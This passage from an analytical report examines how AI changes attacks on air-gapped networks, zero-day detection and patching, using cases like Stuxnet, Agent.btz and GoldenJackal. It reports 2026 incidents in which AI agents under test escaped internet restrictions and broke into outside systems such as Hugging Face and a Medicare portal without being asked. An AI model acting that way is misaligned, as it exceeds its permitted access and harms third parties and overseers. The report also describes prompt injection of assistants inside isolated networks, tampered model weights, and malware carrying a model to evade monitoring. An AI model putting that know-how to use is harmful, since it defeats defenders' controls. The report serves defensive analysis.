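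Other accounts describe the entry differently. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a USB stick, which somebody inserted into a military laptop in the Middle East. According to a presentation from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, the stick had been lying in a car park. Investigators collected thousands of sticks but never identified the first one, so the public record doesn't establish which account is correct. In all the accounts, though, the malware arrived on a USB stick.

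The attack apparently needed no zero-day. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, reports that Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk. The Pentagon could have stopped that kind of worm by switching off a Windows feature that automatically starts programs on a newly inserted drive. Some people who dealt with the infection doubted that a spy agency would have launched such a weak attack. Lynn agreed that the malware was not very capable, but said this showed how badly the Pentagon needed a new approach.

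Agent.btz's attempts to contact an outside server for instructions revealed its presence. Nakashima writes that officials found no evidence that it reached the server or passed secret documents to an enemy. However, MITRE notes in *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of attack methods, that the malware also wrote information about each infected computer onto USB sticks. Some technical details may therefore have left the classified networks on those sticks. Daniel (2010) reports in *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* that Lynn called the incident "a significant compromise".

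The clean-up took nearly 14 months. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month. The air gap seems to have prevented a serious theft, but it did little to limit the disruption once the worm was inside.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel. It had at least two main versions, which spread in very different ways. According to Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), an analysis by a specialist in industrial security, someone had to install the first version directly on a computer or pass an infected project file to an engineer, who then opened it in the software for programming controllers. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, also reports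 that the early version spread only through such files.

The later version, which appeared in 2009, could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) found that the malware exploited four Windows flaws for which Microsoft had no patch. Langner suspects that the attackers needed it to copy itself because they had lost their direct way in through authorised staff. If so, the unpatched flaws partly replaced that access. The attackers no longer had to get the malware onto one particular engineer's computer, because it could spread through many computers until somebody carried it to the right one.

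Symantec traced 12,000 Stuxnet infections back to ten original ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Langner argues that the attackers infected contractors, who had weaker security than Natanz but could bring their laptops and USB sticks inside. The ten original infections came between 12 hours and 28 days after the attackers finished building the version they used, 19 days on average. An AI model that builds an exploit in a day would not have shortened that delay.

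Someone at Natanz may also have knowingly helped the attackers. *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence posed as a mechanic, collected information about the plant and later brought in the malware on a USB stick. Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility* adds that he may instead have infected the computer of a colleague, who then carried the malware the last part of the way.

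In 2024, a Dutch newspaper named a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, who apparently brought in an early version of Stuxnet with a water pump, according to Cyber Daily. OODA Loop's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* says it is unclear how much he knew and exactly how the malware got in. This account differs from the earlier one about the man and the method, but both fit Langner's view that the first version needed someone with direct access.

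Stuxnet-infected computers with internet access reported their names, addresses and software to the attackers' servers. But the attackers could not rely on a connection to the computers that programmed the centrifuges' controllers, so they put all the instructions for the sabotage into the malware. When Iran blocked the servers in August 2010, the attackers lost their remaining online control. The sabotage could continue without them, and they could not have called it off.

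The zero-days made Stuxnet easier to notice. Langner writes that the first version looked much like an ordinary project file, while the later one behaved so strangely that any antivirus researcher would want a closer look. The Belarusian company VirusBlokAda reported the later version in June 2010, at least a year after it began to spread. By late September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran.

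### ESET's review of 17 toolkits

Most attacks on air-gapped networks have aimed to steal information rather than cause damage as Stuxnet did. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 publicly known malware toolkits for such networks and found that all were built for espionage, though at least one could also do sabotage. All 17 attacked Windows and used USB drives to carry data across the gap.

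Most of the toolkits did not need an accomplice on site. The attackers first infected a computer with internet access, often by email, and the malware waited for somebody to insert a USB drive. A few toolkits had no online part, which suggests that the attackers had a person on site to prepare the drive and bring back the results. Three examples are Brutal Kangaroo, EZCheese and ProjectSauron (The Hacker News, 2021).

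Once the drive was plugged into the isolated computer, the malware could use a flaw in Windows to run on its own, trick a user into opening a fake document or installer, or wait for an accomplice to start it. Over 75 percent of the toolkits used malicious shortcut files or the automatic-start feature, either to get onto the first isolated computer or to spread from there. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws in its handling of shortcut files over the previous decade, so attackers had enough flaws of this kind without AI.

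The toolkits gave their operators much less control than an internet connection would have. About half could only send data out, so the malware inside had a fixed list of tasks. Most of the others accepted a few simple commands, such as one to steal files of a certain type, but each command arrived only when somebody next carried the drive across.

ESET counted only malware with a hidden way to send data back across the gap, which excludes a program that enters the network, destroys a machine and sends nothing back. That partly explains why all 17 were spying tools. ESET also learns of new malware mainly from its customers' computers, and isolated computers can't send it reports. Attackers may have used suppliers' updates or transfer devices more often than ESET found.

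ESET found no confirmed real attack that used sound, heat or radio signals to get data across an air gap. Guri has done this in laboratory experiments, but his research assumes that the attacker already has access inside the isolated network, according to the Ben-Gurion presentation.

### GoldenJackal

In 2024, the security company ESET reported that a spying group called GoldenJackal had attacked air-gapped computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and had used newer tools against a government organisation in the European Union between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET cannot tie the group to any country. It isn't known how the group first got onto the victims' internet-connected computers, but Kaspersky, another security company, had earlier seen it use infected documents and altered software.

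ESET could reconstruct most of what happened next at the embassy. When somebody put a USB stick into an infected computer connected to the internet, the malware copied itself onto the stick, probably disguised as a folder. A user who tried to open the folder on an isolated computer would have started the malware, which then saved a description of that computer on the stick. When somebody plugged the stick back into the connected computer, the malware sent the description to the attackers, and their server sent back programs to run on the isolated one. Those programs started the next time somebody plugged the stick into the isolated computer.

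ESET mentions no zero-day in this crossing. The attackers relied on a user mistaking a program for a folder and on staff using the same USB stick on both connected and isolated computers. Before the attackers could run anything new, the stick had to enter the isolated network, return to a connected computer and enter the isolated network again. It then had to return to a connected computer once more to deliver any stolen documents. A rule against taking sticks back to connected computers would have stopped the attackers from going further, even after the first infection.

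The attackers probably got documents out of the isolated computer. ESET found a tool on the connected computer that took files from USB sticks and sent them to the attackers, but it never found the part that would have copied them from the isolated computer. ESET's first sign of the group was malware it found in May 2022 and couldn't attribute to anyone. When the attackers then used a tool similar to one Kaspersky had described, ESET was able to identify the group and recognise its earlier attack on the embassy.

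### What AI changes on each route

All these attacks began before AI models could reliably build exploits, so estimating what AI adds requires some guesswork as well as the recent tests of these models.

The best evidence concerns the connected organisations around an isolated network, where Stuxnet, GoldenJackal and most of the toolkits in ESET's review started. An attacker already inside a contractor's office network could use a model like those that took over AISI's Zero Energy range to find the computers where engineers prepare USB sticks and updates. Any estimate of how often the attacker would then reach the isolated network would be a guess, because AISI's range had no isolated network next to it.

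AI could also make malware more likely to start once a USB stick is plugged in. A new flaw that let a program on the stick run automatically would mean attackers didn't have to trick a user into starting it, as the group behind GoldenJackal apparently did. The tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra on Windows and other software make it plausible that a model could find such a flaw. However, those tests mostly involved other kinds of flaws, such as those that give an ordinary user full control of a computer, which would help the malware after it had started.

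AI might do the most to weaken isolation by finding flaws in transfer devices. GPT-6 Astra broke into programs that interpret files, but these weren't government guards, which are harder for an outsider to buy and study. If a model found a similar flaw in a guard, the attacker might be able to send in one file after another without needing a person to carry them. A one-way hardware link would still block replies.

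Software barriers offer less certainty than such hardware. During tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that, according to experts, such tests may need an air gap.

AI might make attacks through suppliers easier, since a model could break into several small software companies at once and look for the one whose updates reach the target. A model might also write a malicious change that looks harmless to the supplier's programmers. Both are conjecture, though they follow from what models can already do on networks and with code.

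An insider with a capable model would be more dangerous than one without. Anthropic engineers with no security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight, so a disloyal clerk might no longer need a specialist to prepare a malicious USB stick. The clerk could also describe the network to a model at home and ask what to try the next day. It is unclear how well this would work against a guarded network, but insiders can already do great harm without any exploit. Nakashima notes that the defences the Pentagon added after Agent.btz did not stop a huge transfer of classified information to WikiLeaks. The government charged an army intelligence analyst over the transfer.

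More groups may also become able to attack air-gapped networks, because AI models can do much of the programming involved. According to ESET, only well-resourced groups of the kind that often work for governments have built toolkits to do this, since crossing an air gap takes far more work than breaking into a connected system. ESET thought it unusual that the group behind GoldenJackal had built two in five years. But AI models can't do everything Stuxnet required. Symantec estimated that it took five to ten core developers about six months, and that the attackers also needed the plant's design and a copy of its equipment to test the malware on. Langner, too, thinks the intelligence, infiltration and testing were the parts that required a state's resources.

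### Malware that decides for itself

An AI model could in principle replace some of the control that attackers lose at an air gap. Malware that contained a model could examine an unfamiliar network, choose what to do and correct its mistakes without contacting anyone. NSA analysts noticed Agent.btz because it requested instructions from an outside server, and the NSA stopped it on a test computer by replying with an order to shut down. Malware containing a model would not need to request instructions, so it would be harder to notice this way, and the shutdown method would not work if it made no requests.

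This remains a conjecture about frontier models. The models that took over Zero Energy were far too large to run on an office computer. A small model would fit on a USB stick, but it would be much less capable. It would also run slowly on an ordinary computer and might noticeably slow the computer down.

More modestly, attackers could use a large model beforehand to write conventional malware with plans for many different networks. Stuxnet worked without contact with its operators, but its developers knew a great deal about Natanz. A model could help attackers plan for what they don't know, and it could rehearse the attack on a simulated network. It still couldn't supply local details, such as the unusual name of the server where a ministry's planning office keeps its war plans, or the fact that a waterworks replaced a pump last month.

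### AI systems inside isolated networks

Owners of isolated networks have begun to install AI models themselves. In June 2026, the software company Palantir introduced a system that runs open models from the chip maker NVIDIA on US agencies' air-gapped computers, according to *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026). The agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the results. *AI in the Dark* (Gheorghe-Roman, 2026), a talk at a software conference, describes putting an AI service into regular use in an air-gapped defence setting, where the model can operate other software without an internet connection. The talk also covers the risk of made-up answers and the need for human oversight.

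A model like this might solve an intruder's problem with computing power. Malware on the network, or a disloyal employee, could try to use the owner's model to search for flaws and plan the next step. How much that would help depends on what the model is good at and what the owner lets it do. A model that summarises reports may be poor at attacking networks, and an assistant that can only answer questions is less useful to an intruder than one that can run programs and open files across the network.

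A document from outside could also mislead the model. An attacker might hide instructions in a report that enters through a guard in the normal way, and an assistant with access to other software might follow them. The file would contain only text, so the guard would find no program to remove. The grid operator's assistant in the earlier example had the same weakness, but an assistant that can act on its own might not need a tired employee to carry out the bad advice.

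Installing a model on an isolated network also means bringing in more files from outside, first for the model itself and again whenever a better one replaces it. A model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. If an attacker had altered it at the supplier, staff would be unlikely to notice during an ordinary file check. These dangers are conjectural, but they are reasons to limit what an installed model can reach and to record what people ask it to do.

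### Something still has to cross

AI can make an infected USB stick more common and more effective, but somebody still has to carry it in. The earlier invented example gave an attacker a 1 percent chance of reaching an isolated network. Suppose this consists of a 10 percent chance of infecting a computer where staff load their sticks, a 20 percent chance that an infected stick then crosses, and a 50 percent chance that the malware starts on the other side:

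0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01

Now suppose AI raises the first figure to 50 percent and the third to 100 percent. The chance of reaching the network becomes 10 percent (0.5 × 0.2 × 1), ten times what it was. The attacker must still stay unnoticed, and the chance of that is again 50 percent. If the model is certain to take over once inside, the whole attack succeeds one time in 20 (0.1 × 1 × 0.5) instead of one in 200. Isolation would then protect the network much less than the earlier calculation suggested, even though the air gap had not changed.

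The owner has the most control over the middle figure, the chance that an infected stick crosses. Cutting it from 20 percent to 2 percent brings the chance of reaching the network back down to 1 percent, and the whole attack again succeeds only one time in 200. The Pentagon tried something like this in November 2008, when it banned USB drives worldwide. The ban was unpopular with officers in the field, many of whom relied on the drives for combat imagery and reports. Some wore them on lanyards around their necks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked*. The Pentagon relaxed the ban in February 2010, after putting other protections in place.

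## Whether defenders notice an unknown flaw being used

Security software that looks for known attacks usually misses an exploit for an unknown flaw. Defenders can still notice what the intruder does next, but they are often slow to do so. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on break-ins that the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025, gives a median of 14 days between an intrusion and its discovery, and 122 days for espionage. AI agents' intrusions have often been conspicuous so far. But the faster of the two models that took over AISI's Zero Energy range typically needed about 15 hours, so an alarm after two weeks would be far too late.

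### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

An ordinary antivirus program works largely by comparing each new file or connection with a list of signatures, which are recorded traits of earlier attacks, such as the fingerprint of a harmful file or the address of a server that attackers have used. An exploit for a zero-day isn't on the list until somebody discovers the attack and reports it, the antivirus companies write a signature, and their customers download it.

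An attack that uses a zero-day may still include parts that defenders have seen before. The exploit only gets the attacker in, and the program it installs may match a known signature. The defenders described by Hutchins and colleagues stopped a zero-day attack because they recognised how the exploit was packaged.

The other main method is to learn what is normal on a network and flag anything that departs from it. Suppose an infected document gives an attacker control of the claims clerk's computer at the insurance office. The document reader starts a program it has never started before. The clerk's account, which normally opens one server during office hours, tries to log in to 40 servers at two in the morning. A settings file changes, and several gigabytes of data leave for an address nobody in the office has ever used. A monitoring program can flag all these events without any information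 about the flaw.

Innocent events can look as strange as an intrusion, such as a technician working late to replace a server. If an office's computers record a million events a day and the monitoring program wrongly flags one in 10,000, the staff get 100 false alarms daily. They can easily overlook five real alarms caused by an intruder.

In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) suggest using AI to sort these alarms. They also recommend decoys, fake systems that exist only to attract intruders. Employees have no reason to open a decoy, so almost any contact with one is worth investigating, whichever flaw the intruder used to get in.

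Neither method works well on equipment that can't run monitoring software, including most routers and firewalls at a network's edge. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review of zero-days, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 14 that attackers used against such devices in 2025. They think the real number was higher because defenders can see little of what happens on these devices.

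### Many chances to catch an intruder

Taking over a network involves many steps, and defenders may notice any of them. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps. If defenders have a 2 percent chance of noticing each step, an intruder has a 52 percent chance of completing all 32 unnoticed (0.98³²). That chance falls to 19 percent if defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each step, and to 3 percent if they have a 10 percent chance. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling research that similarly found that modest improvements in detection sharply reduced attackers' success.

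Failed attempts also give defenders chances to notice an intruder. An intruder who needs two tries at each of 32 steps gives them 64 chances. If they have a 2 percent chance of noticing each try, the intruder stays unnoticed only 27 percent of the time. But the chances are not really independent. An intruder can fail repeatedly on a server nobody monitors without setting off an alarm.

### How long attacks have stayed hidden

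The best-known figures measure different periods. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study tracked flaws from their private discovery, whether or not anyone used them in an attack. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) counted from the first attack the researchers could find. Both studies stopped counting when the flaw became public. Mandiant measures dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery. It includes intrusions of all kinds, only 32 percent of which began with an exploit.

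| What the figure measures | Source | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Life of a zero-day, from private discovery to publication | Ablon and Bogart | 6.9 years on average |
| Attacks using a zero-day, from first known use to publication | Bilge and Dumitras | 312 days on average, median 8 months |
| Dwell time, all intrusions investigated in 2025 | Mandiant | Median 14 days |
| Dwell time, espionage | Mandiant | Median 122 days |
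| Dwell time, intrusions with malware called BRICKSTORM | Mandiant | 393 days on average |

Bilge and Dumitras used records from 11 million Windows computers that ran Symantec's security software. For each file that the software had identified as exploiting a particular flaw, they looked up when it had first appeared on any of the computers. For 18 flaws, a harmful file had appeared before the flaw became public. Nobody had previously listed 11 of these flaws as zero-days, so the early attacks using them had gone unnoticed even after the flaws became public.

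These attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months. The longest exploited a flaw in Windows shortcut files that Stuxnet also used. Most were small, and 15 of the 18 flaws turned up on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Antivirus companies have little to find when an attack targets only a few carefully chosen victims.

The averages could be too low, because the records began in February 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier. The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts knew about, including some that attackers used through websites or documents, or against very few targets. On the other hand, some victims may have noticed an attack months before the flaw became public. The study is 14 years old, and monitoring has improved since.

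In RAND's data, other people rarely found the same flaw. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had discovered and disclosed only 0.87 percent of a given stockpile after 90 days, and 40 percent after 14 years, the longest period in the data. Federal Times (2017) reported that about 40 percent of the flaws RAND studied were still unknown to the public when it published its results.

Zero-days lasted for years in RAND's data, but typically for less than a year after their first known use in Symantec's. We would expect this difference if using a flaw tends to expose it. But Bilge and Dumitras had only four years of Symantec records and counted only flaws that had become public, so they could not have found an attack that stayed secret for seven years.

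### Dwell times and recent zero-days

The median dwell time fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to a news report on Fixed Intel, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the latest increase largely to espionage and to North Koreans who got jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

The low median is partly due to ransomware gangs, which lock up a company's data and have to announce themselves to demand payment. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first heard of the break-in from the attackers. Across all cases, the victims' own staff found the first evidence 52 percent of the time, outsiders told them 34 percent of the time, and the attackers told them 14 percent of the time. The median was nine days when the staff found the intruder and 25 days when an outsider told them, according to longform.social.

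These figures leave out every intrusion that nobody has discovered, so the true times could be much longer. Spies who used the BRICKSTORM malware placed it on network equipment that had no monitoring software and stayed for over a year on average. Many companies keep their activity logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the malware, they have deleted the records that would show how the spies got in and what they took.

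Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They define a zero-day as a flaw that somebody exploited before a patch was publicly available. Nearly half of the 90 were in business products, many of them in security and networking devices.

The security firm VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23.4 percent of them, or about 116, on or before the day they were published, compared with 28.9 percent in 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). So there was no sign by June that AI had caused a surge in zero-day attacks. It may be too early to tell, since many of the attacks in Bilge and Dumitras's study took more than half a year to come to light.

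### The risk of losing a zero-day

An attacker who uses a zero-day may lose it. If one victim notices the intrusion and works out how it happened, the software's maker can release a patch that protects the other targets. Attackers therefore have a reason to save zero-days for important victims and use each one sparingly.

Bilge and Dumitras report that some buyers of exploits paid in instalments that depended on the flaw remaining unpatched. In 2011, the attackers who broke into the security company RSA sent their exploit to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to use it as much as possible while it still worked.

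The price of replacing an unknown flaw determines how careful an attacker needs to be when using it. Bilge and Dumitras put the top price of a new flaw at about $250,000 in 2012. If each use carries a 10 percent chance of losing the flaw, each use costs the attacker $25,000 on average, which is too much for a break-in at a small insurance office. If AI reduces the price of a replacement to $20,000, the average falls to $2,000, and many more targets become worth attacking.

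AI also makes it riskier for an attacker to save a zero-day for later. If dozens of companies use AI models to search the same code for flaws, one of them may soon find the one the attacker is saving, so the attacker has a reason to use it now.

There are early signs that attackers are using zero-days with less restraint, though AI explains only some of these signs. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely rather than save it, and Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented that. Charrier and colleagues also report that groups linked to China seem to share exploits that a few well-funded teams would once have kept to themselves. Groups seeking money used nine zero-days in 2025, up from five in 2024, but they had used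 ten in 2023, before AI could have helped much.

More frequent use should make each zero-day easier to discover, because it leaves evidence with more victims. But losing one also hurts the attacker less. A defender who closes one hole can no longer assume that the intruder has lost a rare exploit and will need months to replace it. Small utilities, which have relied partly on not being worth using a zero-day on, would lose that protection. A spy agency with many zero-days might still keep the best ones for classified networks, where a failed attempt could waste years of preparation.

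### How noticeable are AI attackers?

British officials judged in early 2026 that attacks by AI agents set off alerts that defenders could notice. They made that judgment before the release of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so it may not hold for the strongest models now. It also applies only where the target has a system that raises alerts and people who read them.

AISI showed how much depends on that system when it had several frontier models attack a test copy of its own research platform. The copy ran on Amazon's cloud service and had the same alarms as the real platform, according to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One found a way for less than £150, by combining five steps that the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed.

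A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud platform and had sensors on its machines, correctly flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected traffic from the test copy.

One product therefore missed behaviour that another flagged as suspicious. AISI does not say whether the advanced system flagged the five-step attack itself, or whether anyone would have responded in time to stop it. The weaknesses were mistakes in the platform's setup rather than zero-days in commercial software. Like zero-days, though, they were unknown to the owner, so a list of known attacks would not have helped.

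Irregular's tests suggest that AI models are improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its evasion score was 52 percent, almost the same as Sol's. The test set has only 22 tasks across three areas, so the evasion scores are based on few tasks. An attacker who can make many attempts also may not need a much higher score.

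Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI agents to become harder to detect than human intruders. A human team tends to develop habits that defenders learn to recognise, whereas an agent can work differently each time. Agents may also blend in with the AI assistants that companies now use to run their computers. In 2025 Google found malware that prompted a language model to rewrite its entire code every hour, which would quickly make any signature used to detect it useless. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has studied how to detect such agents. Their forecast also fits poorly with the alerts that agents have set off so far.

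An AI company can sometimes notice an attack that its customers are carrying out. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. It reported the campaign that November and said it believed the group was working for the Chinese state. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic could see activity against many targets at once, while each target could see only its own part. AI companies can't monitor attackers this way when they run an open model on their own computers, so this kind of warning may become less common.

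Speed may matter more than stealth. Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days is about 22 times as long as the 15 hours that the faster model typically needed on Zero Energy. An intruder this fast could be noisy and still finish before anyone investigates. Human criminals have also left defenders less time. Some groups specialise in breaking in and pass their access to others, and the median handover time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the groups now cooperate directly.

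Defenders can also use AI to respond faster. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, names threat detection as one of three areas where AI could help them. A company's AI system could investigate each alarm within minutes and disconnect a suspicious computer, but it would also disconnect some employees who had done nothing wrong. A hospital or a power station might not tolerate many such mistakes.

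### Who noticed the 2026 agent incidents

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got into outside systems or targeted outsiders, though no one had asked them to. These incidents differ from hostile attacks, but they show who notices an AI intruder and how quickly.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion itself, largely with AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the company detected the attack within days of its start on 11 July and stopped it two days after detecting it. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, and it informed Hugging Face the next day.

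OpenAI reports that its monitoring had already raised alarms about agents' behaviour inside its research systems on 27 June and 5 July. After the first alarm, staff traced the activity to a test and decided they didn't need to stop it. After the second, they took the affected service offline and made changes, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got onto the internet by another route. The monitoring had worked, but the people responding didn't realise how serious the problem was.

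Anthropic checked more than 141,000 of its own test runs and discovered in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June, but nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

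AISI took three days to notice an incident in one of its own tests. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents in a test with internet access began targeting real people and organisations on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Nobody had been watching the test as it ran, and AISI says that doing so could have revealed the problem sooner.

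Hugging Face is the only victim in these cases known to have discovered the intrusion by itself. Anthropic found its three cases by reading complete records of what its models had done, which no victim of a hostile attack would have. The two organisations that noticed nothing are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but they show that an AI intruder can go unnoticed.

### Watching an isolated network

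Unusual behaviour should be easier to spot on an isolated network, particularly one that controls machines. At the waterworks, the same few computers request readings from the same pump controllers all day. A new login or an unfamiliar command stands out more there than in an insurance office, where people browse the web and install programs. A monitoring program can learn the waterworks' routine from the network's own traffic, so it needs little information from outside.

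An attempt to contact the internet is also suspicious in itself, since nothing on an air-gapped network should make one. Defenders detected Agent.btz this way in 2008. Malware that sends data out on USB sticks doesn't try to contact the internet, but each stick may take weeks to come back, and somebody may find the malware in that time.

Signatures work less well across an air gap because somebody has to carry the updates in. If the waterworks updates its antivirus program once a month, each new signature arrives about two weeks late on average. This delay matters little for a zero-day. In Bilge and Dumitras's data, such an attack typically lasted eight months before the flaw became public, so two more weeks would lengthen it by about 6 percent. The delay matters much more for ordinary malware, which the insurance office's software might recognise the same day. A site that updates once a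 year would have a serious problem with both.

Some newer tools don't work without a connection. One type relies on a constantly updated count from millions of computers to flag programs that hardly any other computer in the world has. Bilge and Dumitras thought this could catch many zero-day attacks. The waterworks could instead keep its own list of approved programs, which may work better on a network where the software seldom changes.

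The owner of an isolated network also gets less help from outsiders, who were the first to alert the victim in about a third of Mandiant's cases. A security company that sees an insurance office's stolen data arriving at a criminals' server can warn the office, but it can't see malware moving between computers in a sealed control room. The GoldenJackal group began attacking an embassy's air-gapped computers in 2019, and ESET first found traces of the group in 2022.

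Many pump controllers are also too old to run monitoring software, which routers can't run either. The waterworks can instead watch the traffic between controllers, but it needs a list of its devices to tell which ones are out of place. In 2008 the Pentagon couldn't even say how many computers were on its network.

Good monitoring could greatly reduce the risk. In the last calculation for an isolated network, an attacker using AI had a 10 percent chance of getting in, was certain to take over once inside, and had a 50 percent chance of staying unnoticed, so the attack succeeded one time in 20. If monitoring cuts the chance of staying unnoticed to 5 percent, the attack succeeds one time in 200. Monitoring is most likely to work that well against a thief, who has to stay hidden while data is carried out on USB sticks. If malware erases every disk an hour after it arrives, staff have only that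 hour to notice it, and there may be nobody watching at night.

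## Whether flaws are fixed before attackers use them

Large software makers with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed in the six months after April 2026, compared with firms that could not use it. There is no sign that attackers exploited the extra flaws. But a patch protects only the systems that receive it, and isolated systems are often the last to get it. Patching also apparently disrupted the NSA's classified network for three days in November 2026.

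### The race after a patch comes out

If a software maker finds a flaw in its own product and every customer installs the patch, attackers can no longer use the flaw. Until then, the patch also helps attackers, because they can study it to find where the flaw was. Mythos Preview has turned some Windows patches into working exploits within hours. Customers who haven't installed a patch may therefore be in more danger just after its release than they were before.

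How much this speed matters depends on how often a customer installs updates. Suppose patches come out at random times and each customer installs them on a fixed schedule. The table gives the average time per patch during which an attacker has a working exploit and the customer hasn't yet installed the patch. It compares an attacker who needs 22 days to build an exploit, the median for the human specialists in RAND's study, with one who needs one day.

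| Customer installs updates | Exploit takes 22 days | Exploit takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | None | 3 days |
| Every month | 1 day | 14 days |
| Every year | 161 days | 182 days |

The faster attacker extends the exposure of an office that updates monthly from about a day per patch to two weeks. A control room that updates once a year is exposed for about three more weeks, a larger increase in days but only 13 percent, because it was already exposed for more than five months. If the network is isolated, the attacker must still get the exploit onto it.

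### What early access to Mythos changed

The best evidence on whether AI helps defenders fix flaws before attackers use them comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of its participants with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. The 13 were IBM, which joined in May, and the twelve launch partners, which included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco. The Chinese firms could not join because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models in September 2025.

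Mosk counted the flaws that became public in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026. If disclosures at the Glasswing firms and the Chinese firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth at the Glasswing firms is the effect of access to the model. Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws a month for a firm that had been disclosing 29. Disclosures of flaws that could do a lot of damage rose by about 150 percent, so the model wasn't finding only trivial mistakes.

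Most of these seem to be new discoveries rather than old reports the firms had held back. The median time between reserving an official number for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. The firms' own staff found about four of the published flaws per firm each month before the launch and 32 afterwards. When Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected.

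The averages hide large differences between firms:

| Flaws disclosed per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Apple | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Oracle | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Huawei | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| Tenda | 42 | 49 | 30 |

Oracle was not a Glasswing member at launch, but its disclosures grew more than Microsoft's. It may have gained access on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations without naming them, or it may have used other models.

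The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller, and Chinese law requires them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers to publish details before a fix exists. Mosk found no sign that these rules tightened around the launch. But compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 percent. That comparison ends in May because many of those firms may have gained access after that, so it probably misses much of the later growth. Some of the increase may also have come from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February and Chinese firms also could not use. Allowing for that reduces the effect of Mythos Preview to about 60 percent.

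Firms outside the programme may have benefited too. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, now had to compete with the Glasswing firms' own AI searches. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on these firms' products reported 57 percent fewer flaws in them and about two and a half times as many in other firms' products.

### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

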